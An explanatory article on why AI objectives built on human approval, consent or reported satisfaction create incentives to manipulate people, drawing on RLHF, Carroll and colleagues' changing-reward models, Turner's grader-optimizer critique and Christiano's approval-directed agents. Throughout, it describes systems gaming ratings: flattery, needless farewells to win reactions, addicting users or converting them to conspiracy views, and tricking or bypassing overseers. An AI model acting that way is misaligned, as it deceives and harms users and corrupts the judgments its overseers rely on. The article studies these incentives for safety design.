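# Incentives to Manipulate in AI Objectives Based on Human Approval or Consent

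## Approval, consent and satisfaction as targets for an AI system

Developers often train AI systems to earn favourable human judgments. A person picks the better of two chatbot answers, gives an assistant permission to act, or taps a heart under a reply, and the developer counts that response as a sign that the system did well. Unlike a chess result or a temperature reading, these judgments come from people whom the system can influence. A system scored on approval, consent or reported satisfaction can therefore raise its score either by doing what people want or by changing what they say. Some AI safety researchers conclude that rewarding approval gives a system an incentive to manipulate people whenever manipulation would earn more approval than doing what they want.

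Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives numbers that grade them, and adjusts its behaviour so that the numbers grow. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happened into a number: here, 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action in each situation. At first the thermostat's policy is close to random, and after many trials it may settle on switching the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The *objective* is the quantity that training makes as large as possible, usually the expected total of the rewards over a whole run:

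$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

In this formula, π is the policy, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the number of steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. A system that maximizes the total may accept a low reward now to get higher rewards later. This matters when the rewards come from a person the system interacts with repeatedly.

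### Why designers turn to human judgment, and how training uses it

A reward function for a thermostat can be written in one line, and one for chess is nearly as easy because winning is clearly defined. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives harder examples, such as a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The function would have to turn the robot's sensor readings into a number, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but leaves the person unsatisfied. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of mistake with an old phrase about organizations, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

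An alternative is to show the system what to do, but this works only if a person can perform the task. People can often recognise a good result even when they can't produce or define one. Christiano and colleagues used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, although it was unclear how to write a reward function for one by hand.

Their method replaces the hand-written reward function with an *overseer*, the person (or assisted group of people) whose judgment scores the system. The overseer watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It assigns each clip a total predicted reward, R, and treats the chance that the overseer prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

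$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

If two options have equal total predicted reward, the reward model gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring option to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Chess ratings use the same principle to predict who will win from the gap between two players' ratings. Training adjusts the reward model until its probabilities fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

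The method relies on predictions of human judgments because the judgments themselves take people's time. Contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours for a whole experiment, and they judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the policy's reward was a prediction of what a person would have preferred. A policy trained this way can go wrong by exploiting errors in the predictions or errors in people's judgments, and more accurate predictions help only with the first problem.

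Chatbot developers adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the standard version, which OpenAI set out with its InstructGPT model in 2022, a language model first learns to answer questions from written examples. People then compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model toward answers that score highly. Lambert calls the score a proxy, at best correlated with how useful the chatbot is to its users, and reports that optimizing too much for it makes the chatbot worse. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from the version that existed before reinforcement learning.

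Human ratings are no longer the only training signal, or the largest. As of 2026, developers train mathematical and coding skill largely with rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is correct. They also use AI models to do much of the comparing, which costs less than a cent per judgment, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more. Lambert nonetheless expects that AI feedback will never completely replace human data. Some developers also collect ratings directly from users. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT included a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

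### Three things a person can report

*Approval* is a favourable judgment of an action or outcome, expressed by the overseer or user. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are panicking about a presentation the next day. A paid annotator reads a blunt reply and a warm one and marks the warm one as better. The annotator is not the person giving the presentation, judges the replies within moments of reading them, and never learns how the presentation went. The developer treats this judgment as evidence that the warm reply was better. An overseer can also judge a proposed action from a description, before the system takes it.

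*Consent* is a person's permission for something that would otherwise wrong them or be forbidden. The person whom the action affects, or someone entitled to decide for them, must give it beforehand. Nir Eyal's *Informed Consent*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a man who agrees to let a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam. The same touch without his agreement would be a serious violation, even if the exam found a tumour. Consent here shows that the action is permissible, not that it is wise. Dougherty (2021) writes in *Consent* that this kind of consent "releases people from duties".

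Consent is valid only under certain conditions. In medicine, the patient must understand what the physician has disclosed, agree voluntarily, and have the capacity to decide. The patient also agrees to an act under a certain description, so consent to a cancer exam does not permit the physician to touch the patient for other purposes. A designer can build consent into an AI system as a *consent gate*, a rule that allows an action, or declines to count an outcome as a catastrophe, if the people affected consent. The gate only records that they said yes, so the designer has to check separately whether they understood the question and who chose its wording.

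*Reported satisfaction* is feedback that users give after using the system, which the designer treats as a sign that the system served them well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a minimal form of it, the heart (or Love Reaction) that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand receives one.

Approval, consent and satisfaction can each occur without the others. A patient may consent to an operation but think it a bad idea. A user may be delighted that an assistant cancelled an unused subscription without asking. Annotators may approve of a refusal that annoys the user. The Meta team found that its model for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals.

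### The report and what it stands for

Approval, consent and satisfaction are all things that users report, and a developer who trains on these reports hopes that they track something else. Han and colleagues had some reason to hope this about hearts, because users who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. The team therefore trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages.

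The chatbot's helpfulness score, given by a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, fell by 16%. The chatbot also began to say goodbye when users were not leaving, and the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

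The farewells, though the most quotable part of this result, probably explain little of the gain. If the extra farewells received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. Much of the rest may come from the more cheerful tone that the team noticed, which users may have enjoyed. Hearts alone don't show how much of the rise came from better service, and neither does the helpfulness score, since it is based on another group's approval.

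The chatbot was rewarded for needless goodbyes without changing what users wanted, but an AI system can also raise its reward by changing its user's preferences. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a personal assistant that is meant to be useful to its user and learns from the user's reports of how satisfied they are with their current situation. The assistant can raise these ratings by serving the user better, such as by booking the right train or finding a lost document, or by making the user easier to satisfy. If it gets the user hooked on addictive games, the user's preferences become more predictable and easier to meet, and the ratings go up. The user may still rate the result highly, even though they might have rejected the plan at the outset.

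Kumar and colleagues distinguish the *true reward* in such a case from the feedback the system receives. For the assistant, they define the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". The ratings on the form may diverge from this true reward as the user changes. The definition makes the problem easy to state, but it depends on a notion of manipulation and a view about which preferences are ideal, and the ratings provide neither.

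### Influence, manipulation and incentive

*Influence* is any change that a system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences or judgments, good or bad. An assistant that teaches its user to cook influences the user, and may well raise their satisfaction. *Manipulation* is influence that is illegitimate because of how it works on the person, though philosophers disagree about the exact definition. An objective gives a system an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour scores higher than the alternatives, even if the system never finds it. An assistant scored on user ratings therefore has an incentive for whichever influence raises the ratings most, whether that is cooking lessons or addictive games.

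A system may have an incentive to manipulate people but fail to act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) lists several reasons: the system may have too little data, training or capacity, or its training process may settle on a merely decent policy and stop improving. For example, an assistant that has never recommended a game has had no chance to learn that games raise its ratings.

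Whether the incentive exists also depends on how capable the system is. If its outputs barely affect people, it may be unable to change people, or doing so may take so much effort that honest service scores better. The same rating form can therefore be harmless with a weak assistant but give a more persuasive one a strong incentive to manipulate. The time horizon also matters. Carroll and colleagues point out that no recommender system can addict someone with a single suggestion, but a capable one that maximizes engagement over many steps could try to do so gradually.

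Carroll and colleagues ascribe *intention* to a system when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also cite a stricter test modelled on criminal law, under which the assistant intends its user's dependence on games if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the dependence, foresees that its recommendations will cause it, and benefits from it. Training can produce such recommendations without this foresight. If game recommendations happen to precede high ratings, the learning algorithm makes them more frequent, and the resulting policy need not represent the user's dependence at all.

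Manipulative behaviour can arise even where the objective does not favour it, for instance when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its internet training text. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice. Incentives are also useful for preventing manipulation because an analyst can often work them out from the training set-up before deployment, given assumptions about how the system can affect people. Judging intention usually requires access to what the system represents about the world, which is hard to obtain for language models.

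## The argument that rewarding approval rewards producing approval

The argument that objectives based on approval, consent or reported satisfaction lead systems to influence people has five premises:

1. The system's score depends on a human judgment.
2. That judgment depends on the person's beliefs, preferences and mood.
3. The system's actions can change those beliefs, preferences and mood.
4. Some of these changes raise the score more cheaply than doing the task well, meaning that they add more to the score for the same time or effort.
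5. Training searches hard enough to find them.

The argument establishes only an incentive unless it includes the last premise, which lets it predict behaviour. Concluding that a system will manipulate people also requires showing that the influence is illegitimate.

The premises about judgment and influence concern the structure of the training set-up, which an analyst can draw as a diagram of causes and effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proved that an incentive to influence a variable is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to something the system is scored on. A user's mood meets this condition if it affects the user's rating. Whether the incentive actually exists depends on how much influencing the variable would raise the score compared with the alternatives. A recommender system may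 gain engagement by making its users more predictable, as Carroll and colleagues point out, but it has an incentive to do so only if it would gain less by recommending better things.

### A decision process in which the person can change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed reward function with a whole family of them. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

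$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score the person would give in cognitive state θ when action a takes the world from s to s′. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. An action can therefore change both the world and the cognitive state of the person who evaluates the action.

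The objective has to specify which cognitive state scores each step. A natural choice is the one the person is in at the time, which gives what Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward:

$$U_{RT} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

H is the planning horizon, the number of steps that count. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks implicitly have this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

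The paper's main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At every step, a recommender can show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps or restores his original outlook. The original Bob scores the conspiracy content at -100, while Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Showing him the content therefore scores -100 the first time and +100 each later time.

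Whether influence earns the higher total also depends on the score for doing nothing. In another example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, inaction scores +10 under the original outlook. Influence then totals -100 over one step, 0 over two and 100 over three, while inaction totals 10, 20 and 30. Each further step widens the gap by 90. Influence first comes out ahead at the third step for any inaction score from 0 to 33, so the exact score matters little.

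This calculation counts all steps equally. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the process never ends, influencing Bob beats inaction when

$$-100 + \frac{100\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{10}{1-\gamma}$$

which holds for any γ above 0.55. Developers commonly use values above 0.9, so ordinary discounting would not spare Bob.

Someone might defend this outcome by arguing that, if the numbers are right, Bob ends up with far more of what he values, so perhaps the system should give it to him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence assumes that scores from different outlooks share a common scale and can meaningfully be added. They give a second example in which that assumption looks less plausible. Under their original outlook, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Under their influenced outlook, they score inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction under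 either outlook. Yet influencing them once and then stopping gives a total of 0 + 25 = 25 over two steps, while never influencing them gives 5 + 5 = 10. The system gets a higher total by changing the person so that they score everything higher, much like the assistant that raises its ratings by making its user easier to satisfy.

The same arithmetic can also describe influence that many people would welcome. In the example that supplies the +10, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at -100; once energized, she scores it at +100 and wants more. Many people would side with Diana after she is energized but with Bob before he is persuaded. The two cases have the same states, actions and scores, so the mathematics can't justify treating them differently. The model can show that an objective rewards influence,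 but calling that influence manipulation requires a separate value judgment.

### When influence must eventually pay

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about the real-time reward, their Theorem 1. It covers settings that meet four conditions:

- The person has only two possible cognitive states, uninfluenced (θ_N) and influenced (θ_I), and starts uninfluenced.
- The numbers of world states and actions are finite, and nothing happens by chance.
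- The person becomes influenced only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which the system is able to reach.
- Once influenced, the person can never change back.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited number of steps, when policy π starts from world state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s_I′ the state just after the influence action, and Π_N the set of policies that never influence the person. If some policy π and some positive number ε satisfy

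$$\bar r(\pi, s_I', \theta_I) \;-\; \max_{\pi_N \in \Pi_N} \bar r(\pi_N, s_0, \theta_N) \;>\; \varepsilon$$

then for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximize the real-time reward influence the person.

If the system can earn more per step from an influenced person than it ever could from an uninfluenced one, influence becomes optimal once the system plans far enough ahead, because the loss from influencing someone is fixed and the benefit keeps growing. Suppose that the system loses 1,000 points by winning a person over and then earns two extra points per step. It recovers the loss after 500 steps, and any longer horizon favours influence.

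The theorem does not apply to Bob because he returns to his original outlook when the AI does nothing, so his case requires the direct calculation. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, and the average reward per step would be 100 after influence and 10 without it.

With the theorem, the argument no longer has to assume that a system sacrifices little reward to influence people. The influence only has to bring a lasting gain, however small, over a long enough horizon. The theorem does not establish that influenced people give higher scores in the long run, which depends on how people respond. It also assumes that distant rewards count in full. With a discount factor of 0.99, two extra points per step are worth at most 2/(1 - 0.99) = 200 points, so a system would never give up 1,000 points for them.

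### How far ahead the system plans

Bob's case and the theorem both seem to support using short horizons. If a form of influence takes ten steps, a system trained on five-step episodes cannot carry it out or learn that it increases reward. This protects users from slow processes such as habit formation, but it also rules out useful ones, such as teaching a difficult concept over several lessons. Even when the system can influence the user, a short horizon can remove the incentive to do so. The recommender needs only one step to convert Bob, but with a horizon of two it has no time to make up the reward it loses by converting him.

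Some influence, however, increases reward immediately but does harm later. Carroll and colleagues model a recommender that can show a user either news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, and engagement then falls. A recommender that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait to any user who still trusts it. One that plans at least two steps ahead, and replans after each step, shows news because it takes the later drop in engagement into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the approach succeeded.

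The two effects can also combine, so that influencing the person scores higher only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a system that leaves the person alone earns one point per step. A system that tries to influence them loses ten points on each of the first two steps, then earns nine, eight, seven and so on as the benefit wears off. Influence scores higher only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 4 steps to 10 would therefore introduce the incentive to influence, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove it.

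No single horizon is safe against every kind of influence. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait may give a recommender enough time to raise its score through addictive habits. The right choice depends on which kinds of influence are possible in a particular product and how quickly the resulting harm lowers the score. Harm that never lowers the score, such as harm the user fails to notice, will not deter the system at any horizon.

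Designers may also misjudge how far ahead a system effectively plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender picked the video that it predicted would keep the user watching longest during that session. The predicted watch time includes the effects of later recommendations, even though each choice looks myopic. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system and retrains it on the results, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. They suggest treating the longest period covered by the metric as the system's real horizon. Prediction errors and changes in what users watch may weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

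### Whose preferences do the scoring

Real-time scoring rewards the AI for changing Bob's preferences, so a designer might instead score every step by his preferences at one fixed time. One option is to use his preferences at the end, when he has seen how things turned out. Another is to use his preferences at the beginning, so that changing them later earns nothing. The totals over three steps are as follows.

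| Preferences that score all three steps | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob's preferences at each step | +30 | +100 |
| Bob's final preferences | +30 | +300 |
| Bob's initial preferences, if he starts with his original outlook | +30 | -300 |
| Bob's initial preferences, if he starts as a conspiracy theorist | -300 | +300 |

Scoring by final preferences makes the incentive stronger. The original Bob's objection, which counted for -100 under real-time scoring, drops out because he no longer exists when the scoring takes place. Influencing Bob now scores higher even over a single step, with 100 points compared to 10 for not influencing him.

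Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this arrangement. Annotators judge an answer after reading all of it, by which time it may have flattered them, sounded authoritative or left out something they needed to know. The analogy is somewhat strained because it treats each word of an answer as a separate step that may shift the reader's opinion. If a step is a whole answer, the training looks myopic because it rewards only the next answer. In either case, an answer can score higher by influencing the person who grades it.

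Scoring by initial preferences protects the original Bob and removes the direct reward for making people easier to please. But it treats the starting point as authoritative. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. If he drifts back to his old outlook by chance, the system will influence him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the chatbot learns what he values. The chatbot keeps encouraging them even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Updating the learned preferences from time to time may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state will probably ask to stay there.

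Rewarding an AI according to a person's initial preferences can also give it an incentive to change that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him. If the assistant is rewarded according to his initial preferences, it should turn him into a poet and keep him writing, even though Derek will hate the life once he has it and will score every step of it at -10. The assistant isn't rewarded for the change in his preferences itself, but that change accompanies the outcome his earlier self wanted.

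Derek's case counts as an incentive for influence because Carroll and colleagues define the term broadly. An objective creates such an incentive if every policy that maximizes it makes the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This includes side effects as well as changes that themselves raise the score. Under a narrower definition, the assistant would not count as trying to change Derek's mind, but Derek would be just as miserable. Other objectives also use this baseline for scoring, judging outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the system.

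### Objections about people and tasks

The argument applies only to scores that depend on human judgment, and many do not. When a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem, a system gains nothing by persuading people. If a system trains on both kinds of reward, the argument still applies to the part that comes from people. That part tends to cover tasks that programs cannot check, such as giving advice, where people also find it hard to tell a good answer from a persuasive one.

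A more philosophical objection is that people's real values are fairly stable. What varies with mood and circumstance is how accurately people report them, so a better learning method could correct for the variation and recover the values. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a method is available. To separate values from errors, it would need an accurate model of how people err, which it cannot get from behaviour alone. A bad chess move, for example, could come from a beginner who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. If people do have stable values, the conclusion is narrower, but a system scored on what people report still has an incentive to change their reports, whether or not it changes what they care about.

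People may also be hard to persuade. Conspiracy beliefs, for example, tend to be stable, and few people would convert after one recommendation as Bob does. If no available policy would change how a person develops, the incentive disappears. If persuasion only takes more steps or reduces reward along the way, a permanent gain may still outweigh this over a long horizon. But raising a rating seldom requires changing someone's beliefs so much. It may be enough to put them in a good mood, sound confident, or leave out an awkward fact. Designers can't prevent this entirely, because an overseer has to learn something about what the system did in order to judge it.

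In chatbot training, the reward usually comes from a model that predicts human choices rather than directly from people. While the policy trains against a fixed reward model, no annotator reads its answers, so it has nobody to influence. But the reward model was trained on the choices of people who had just read the answers they were comparing. If confident mistakes persuaded them, the reward model will score confident mistakes highly, and the policy will be rewarded for the kind of text that influenced annotators. Its answers will influence people again once the developer releases the chatbot.

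Perhaps the most natural objection is that honest work is often the easiest way to earn approval. A user who asks for a train ticket will be pleased to get the right one, and persuading them to accept the wrong one would take a lot of work and probably fail. This objection is probably correct for easy tasks with visible results.

The objection, however, assumes that the system must choose between doing good work and influencing people, when often it can do both. Suppose that good work raises an assistant's average rating from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5, and that flattery adds another 0.1 with no extra effort. Good work raises the rating far more, but the policy with the highest score does good work and also flatters. Honest work removes the incentive to influence people only if influence takes effort away from the work, or if people notice the influence and mark it down. The incentive is also likely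 to grow as tasks get harder, because each further improvement in the work takes more effort, while flattery takes no more than before. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim, that approval rewards influence wherever a little more of it would add more to the score than it takes away.

### Whether trained systems pursue their reward

The premise that training will find these opportunities may be false, because a system may never come across the manipulation that would be rewarded. Experiments show that some systems do find it. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) reports that a safety-trained language model learned to manipulate some users when researchers trained it to earn users' thumbs-up. The existence of an incentive does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

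Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, raised a deeper objection in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner points out that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, which does not necessarily produce a system that seeks reward and looks for new ways to get it. Those computations may amount to a habit or to a concern for the task itself, and they need not include any representation of the reward. A system that never learned to pursue approval has no reason to invent a scheme for getting more of it.

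Training also doesn't reliably find the best-scoring policy. A small language model sometimes predicts text better after learning from a larger model than after learning from the text alone, which suggests that training on the text alone missed a better solution the small model could represent. A proof about optimal policies, such as Theorem 1, therefore doesn't show what a particular training run will produce.

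Turner later used the term *grader-optimizer* for a system whose main aim is a high score from some evaluator. An agent that wants diamonds judges each plan by how many diamonds it would produce, whereas a grader-optimizer judges the plan by the score it would get from a model that estimates diamonds. If the grader-optimizer found an input that makes this model output an enormous number, it would have reason to use it. The agent that wants diamonds would not, because the input produces no diamonds. Turner expects systems that aim at an overseer's approval to be grader-optimizers and thinks that getting good behaviour out of them would be extremely hard.

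The contrast may be less sharp than the example suggests, and Turner has acknowledged struggling to define it exactly. Both agents choose plans by consulting a model. The diamond-seeker's forecasts can be wrong, and a thorough search may find plans that look good only because of those errors. An evaluator may be able to inspect the whole plan, including the step where the system deceives it, and give that plan a low score. On this view, the danger depends on how well the evaluator notices tricks.

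Turner answers that the agents would also think of different plans. Training that rewards high evaluations teaches a system about the evaluator's weaknesses, while an agent that learned to care about diamonds would rarely consider them. That may be right, but a developer who trains on approval and hopes for a system that cares about the task still has to explain why training would produce that system rather than one that cares about approval. Both systems earn high scores as long as good work and approval coincide.

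Turner's objection weakens the argument, because a trained system will not necessarily look for the policy that would score highest. This leaves no basis for confidently predicting that a system will devise forms of manipulation it never tried in training. But Turner's own account of training still supports a more modest conclusion. If a chatbot sometimes agrees with a user's mistake during training and the user rewards it, the algorithm strengthens whatever produced the agreement. The chatbot can come to agree with mistakes more often without wanting approval or representing the user's state of mind.

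The objection is weakest against systems that search for a high score while they are running. A developer can have a language model write a hundred answers to a question and send the user the one that a reward model rates highest. This selection step optimizes for predicted approval, whatever goals the language model learned. If the most persuasive answer is wrong but the reward model rates it highest, the user receives it.

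## Approval-directed agents

An agent that adds up ratings over time can gain by changing the person who gives them. In 2014, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that instead evaluates each action separately by how a person would rate it (*Approval directed agents*, Arbital's copy of his essay). He expected such an agent to have no reason to manipulate that person.

### Arthur and Hugh

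Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Most of the time Hugh doesn't rate anything, because Arthur only needs to predict his ratings. Hugh can therefore oversee many agents, and the predicted rating can reflect hours of thought even when Arthur chooses in a second.

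Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the rule: pick the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* good "upon reflection". A designer still has to define the operator and the reflection. In the easiest case, the designer has a system that answers questions in ordinary language and asks it what score from 0 to 1 the operator, Hugh, would give each action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano preferred a few hours because much longer reflection might change what Hugh cares about.

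Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less capable of the two limits how good Arthur's actions can be. An agent trained to win at chess may find a winning move that Hugh would call a blunder, but Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano suggests several ways to raise this limit. Hugh could rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, instead of its final moves. The imagined Hugh could have powerful computers and a staff of assistants, and each Arthur could help oversee a more capable successor.

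Approval-directed agents have a lower performance ceiling, but Christiano expects mistakes to do less harm. If the overseer, Hugh, is apathetic and rates proposals superficially, the agent, Arthur, becomes a half-hearted worker, and Hugh will probably notice soon. An agent with the wrong goal may instead work against its users and conceal the problem from them.

The ratings also have to reflect how bad a mistake would be. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano recommends a very bad rating for crossing a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for needless caution. If needless caution earns 0.995 instead of 0, staying put has an expected rating just above 0.995,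 so Arthur stays put. Hugh has to decide how much caution is worth, because Arthur's procedure doesn't determine it.

### Why changing Hugh should gain nothing

Christiano compares Arthur with AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks whichever action leads to the highest expected total of future rewards. If a person types in the rewards, AIXI has an incentive to influence what the person types. At time T, AIXI chooses

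$$a_T = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge T} r_t \;\middle|\; a\right]$$

while Arthur chooses

$$a_T = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{approval}_T(a)\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at time t, and approval_T(a) is Hugh's rating of taking action a at time T. AIXI's total includes the rewards for its later actions, which depend on how its present action affects the person. Arthur's rule includes only the rating of the action being considered.

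Suppose Hugh would rate a flattering report at 0.3 and an honest one at 0.8, but after one flattering report he would rate every later report at 0.95. Over ten daily reports, flattering him on the first day gives a total rating of 0.3 + 9 × 0.95 = 8.85, while ten honest reports give 8. An agent that maximizes the total therefore flatters him. Arthur, the approval-directed agent, compares only the immediate ratings of 0.3 and 0.8, so it writes the honest report even if it can predict exactly how flattery would change Hugh. This is why Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

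Arthur may still influence Hugh a great deal. If Hugh would approve of an action that happens to make him more trusting or dependent, Arthur takes it. The design removes the reward for changing Hugh's later ratings and leaves Hugh to judge whether a change in himself is acceptable.

### Approving the thinking as well as the action

Hugh can also make mistakes even if no one has changed him. Christiano concedes that Hugh may rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. Turner later expected the same of grader-optimizers, which include Arthur as described so far.

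Christiano's answer is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then run a calculation only because Hugh would rate the decision to run it highly, whereas an ordinary Arthur can run any calculation that helps it find highly rated actions. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for proposals that he would misunderstand, so Arthur wouldn't run it.

An approval-directed agent can't check whether Hugh would approve of every step in its computation, because each check is itself a computation with its own steps. Christiano accepts this and points out that every program has steps that run only because they are the next instruction. A programmer may have chosen those steps to produce behaviour Hugh would approve of, but the agent doesn't check each one for his approval.

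One critic objected that internal approval only moves Hugh's errors from actions to steps of reasoning, which he can misjudge just as easily. Christiano has since said that the internal version isn't really relevant to AI built by scaling up current methods. Those methods adjust a network's internal calculations according to how its outputs score, and nobody rates the calculations one by one. In 2014 he doubted that this kind of training could produce an approval-directed agent, but he later came to think it probably could. Such an agent would still lack the protection he had hoped to get from internal approval.

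### How the incentive can return

The imagined Hugh has to learn about an action before he can rate it, and the description may persuade him. A critic put an extreme case to Christiano in which a vast computer simulates Hugh, shows each copy a detailed description of something Arthur could do, and reads his approval off a dial. The critic expected this search to find a sequence of actions whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. Christiano replied that this happens only if Arthur submits whole sequences for approval. If Arthur submits one action at a time, the search can find only single actions that persuade Hugh to approve. He added that the harm would come from describing the sequence to Hugh, not from Arthur carrying it out.

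This second reply is only partly reassuring, because Arthur would carry out an action that no sound judge had approved. Christiano accepted that a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges, and said that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever generates the proposals. He also suggested giving Hugh a second AI system to look for faults in Arthur's proposals. This system could rebut a misleading argument, but it might be unable to respond in time if the proposal threatens Hugh or takes over the computer that records his rating.

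Rating actions in hindsight creates a different incentive to manipulate. Hugh can judge an action better once he has seen its results, and the Arbital essay lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that the imagined Hugh might have. But by then the action may have changed him. Like scoring by Bob's final preferences, hindsight ratings reward a recommender for turning him into a conspiracy theorist, even if it plans only one step ahead. Ratings made beforehand come from the original Bob, who would rather the recommender left him alone.

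Christiano's version for agents that learn from examples falls somewhere in between. Hugh can rate any action at any later time, and Arthur predicts the rating. Christiano notes that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, since Arthur's behaviour affects what Hugh will say, so predictions can be self-fulfilling. If a recommender expects to leave Bob alone, it predicts ratings from the original Bob, and so it leaves him alone. If it expects to convert him, it predicts ratings from the converted Bob, who would give +100 to the content and -100 to inaction, and so it converts him. The recommender isn't trying to change Bob's ratings in either case, but Christiano's rule permits both outcomes.

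Christiano describes a similar loop in which someone other than Hugh enters the ratings. Arthur might start acting on an intruder's ratings as soon as it expects them to appear, and this change in its behaviour might give the intruder the opportunity to enter them. Christiano thought this version might turn out fine with appropriate caution, but he would not use it where the stakes were high.

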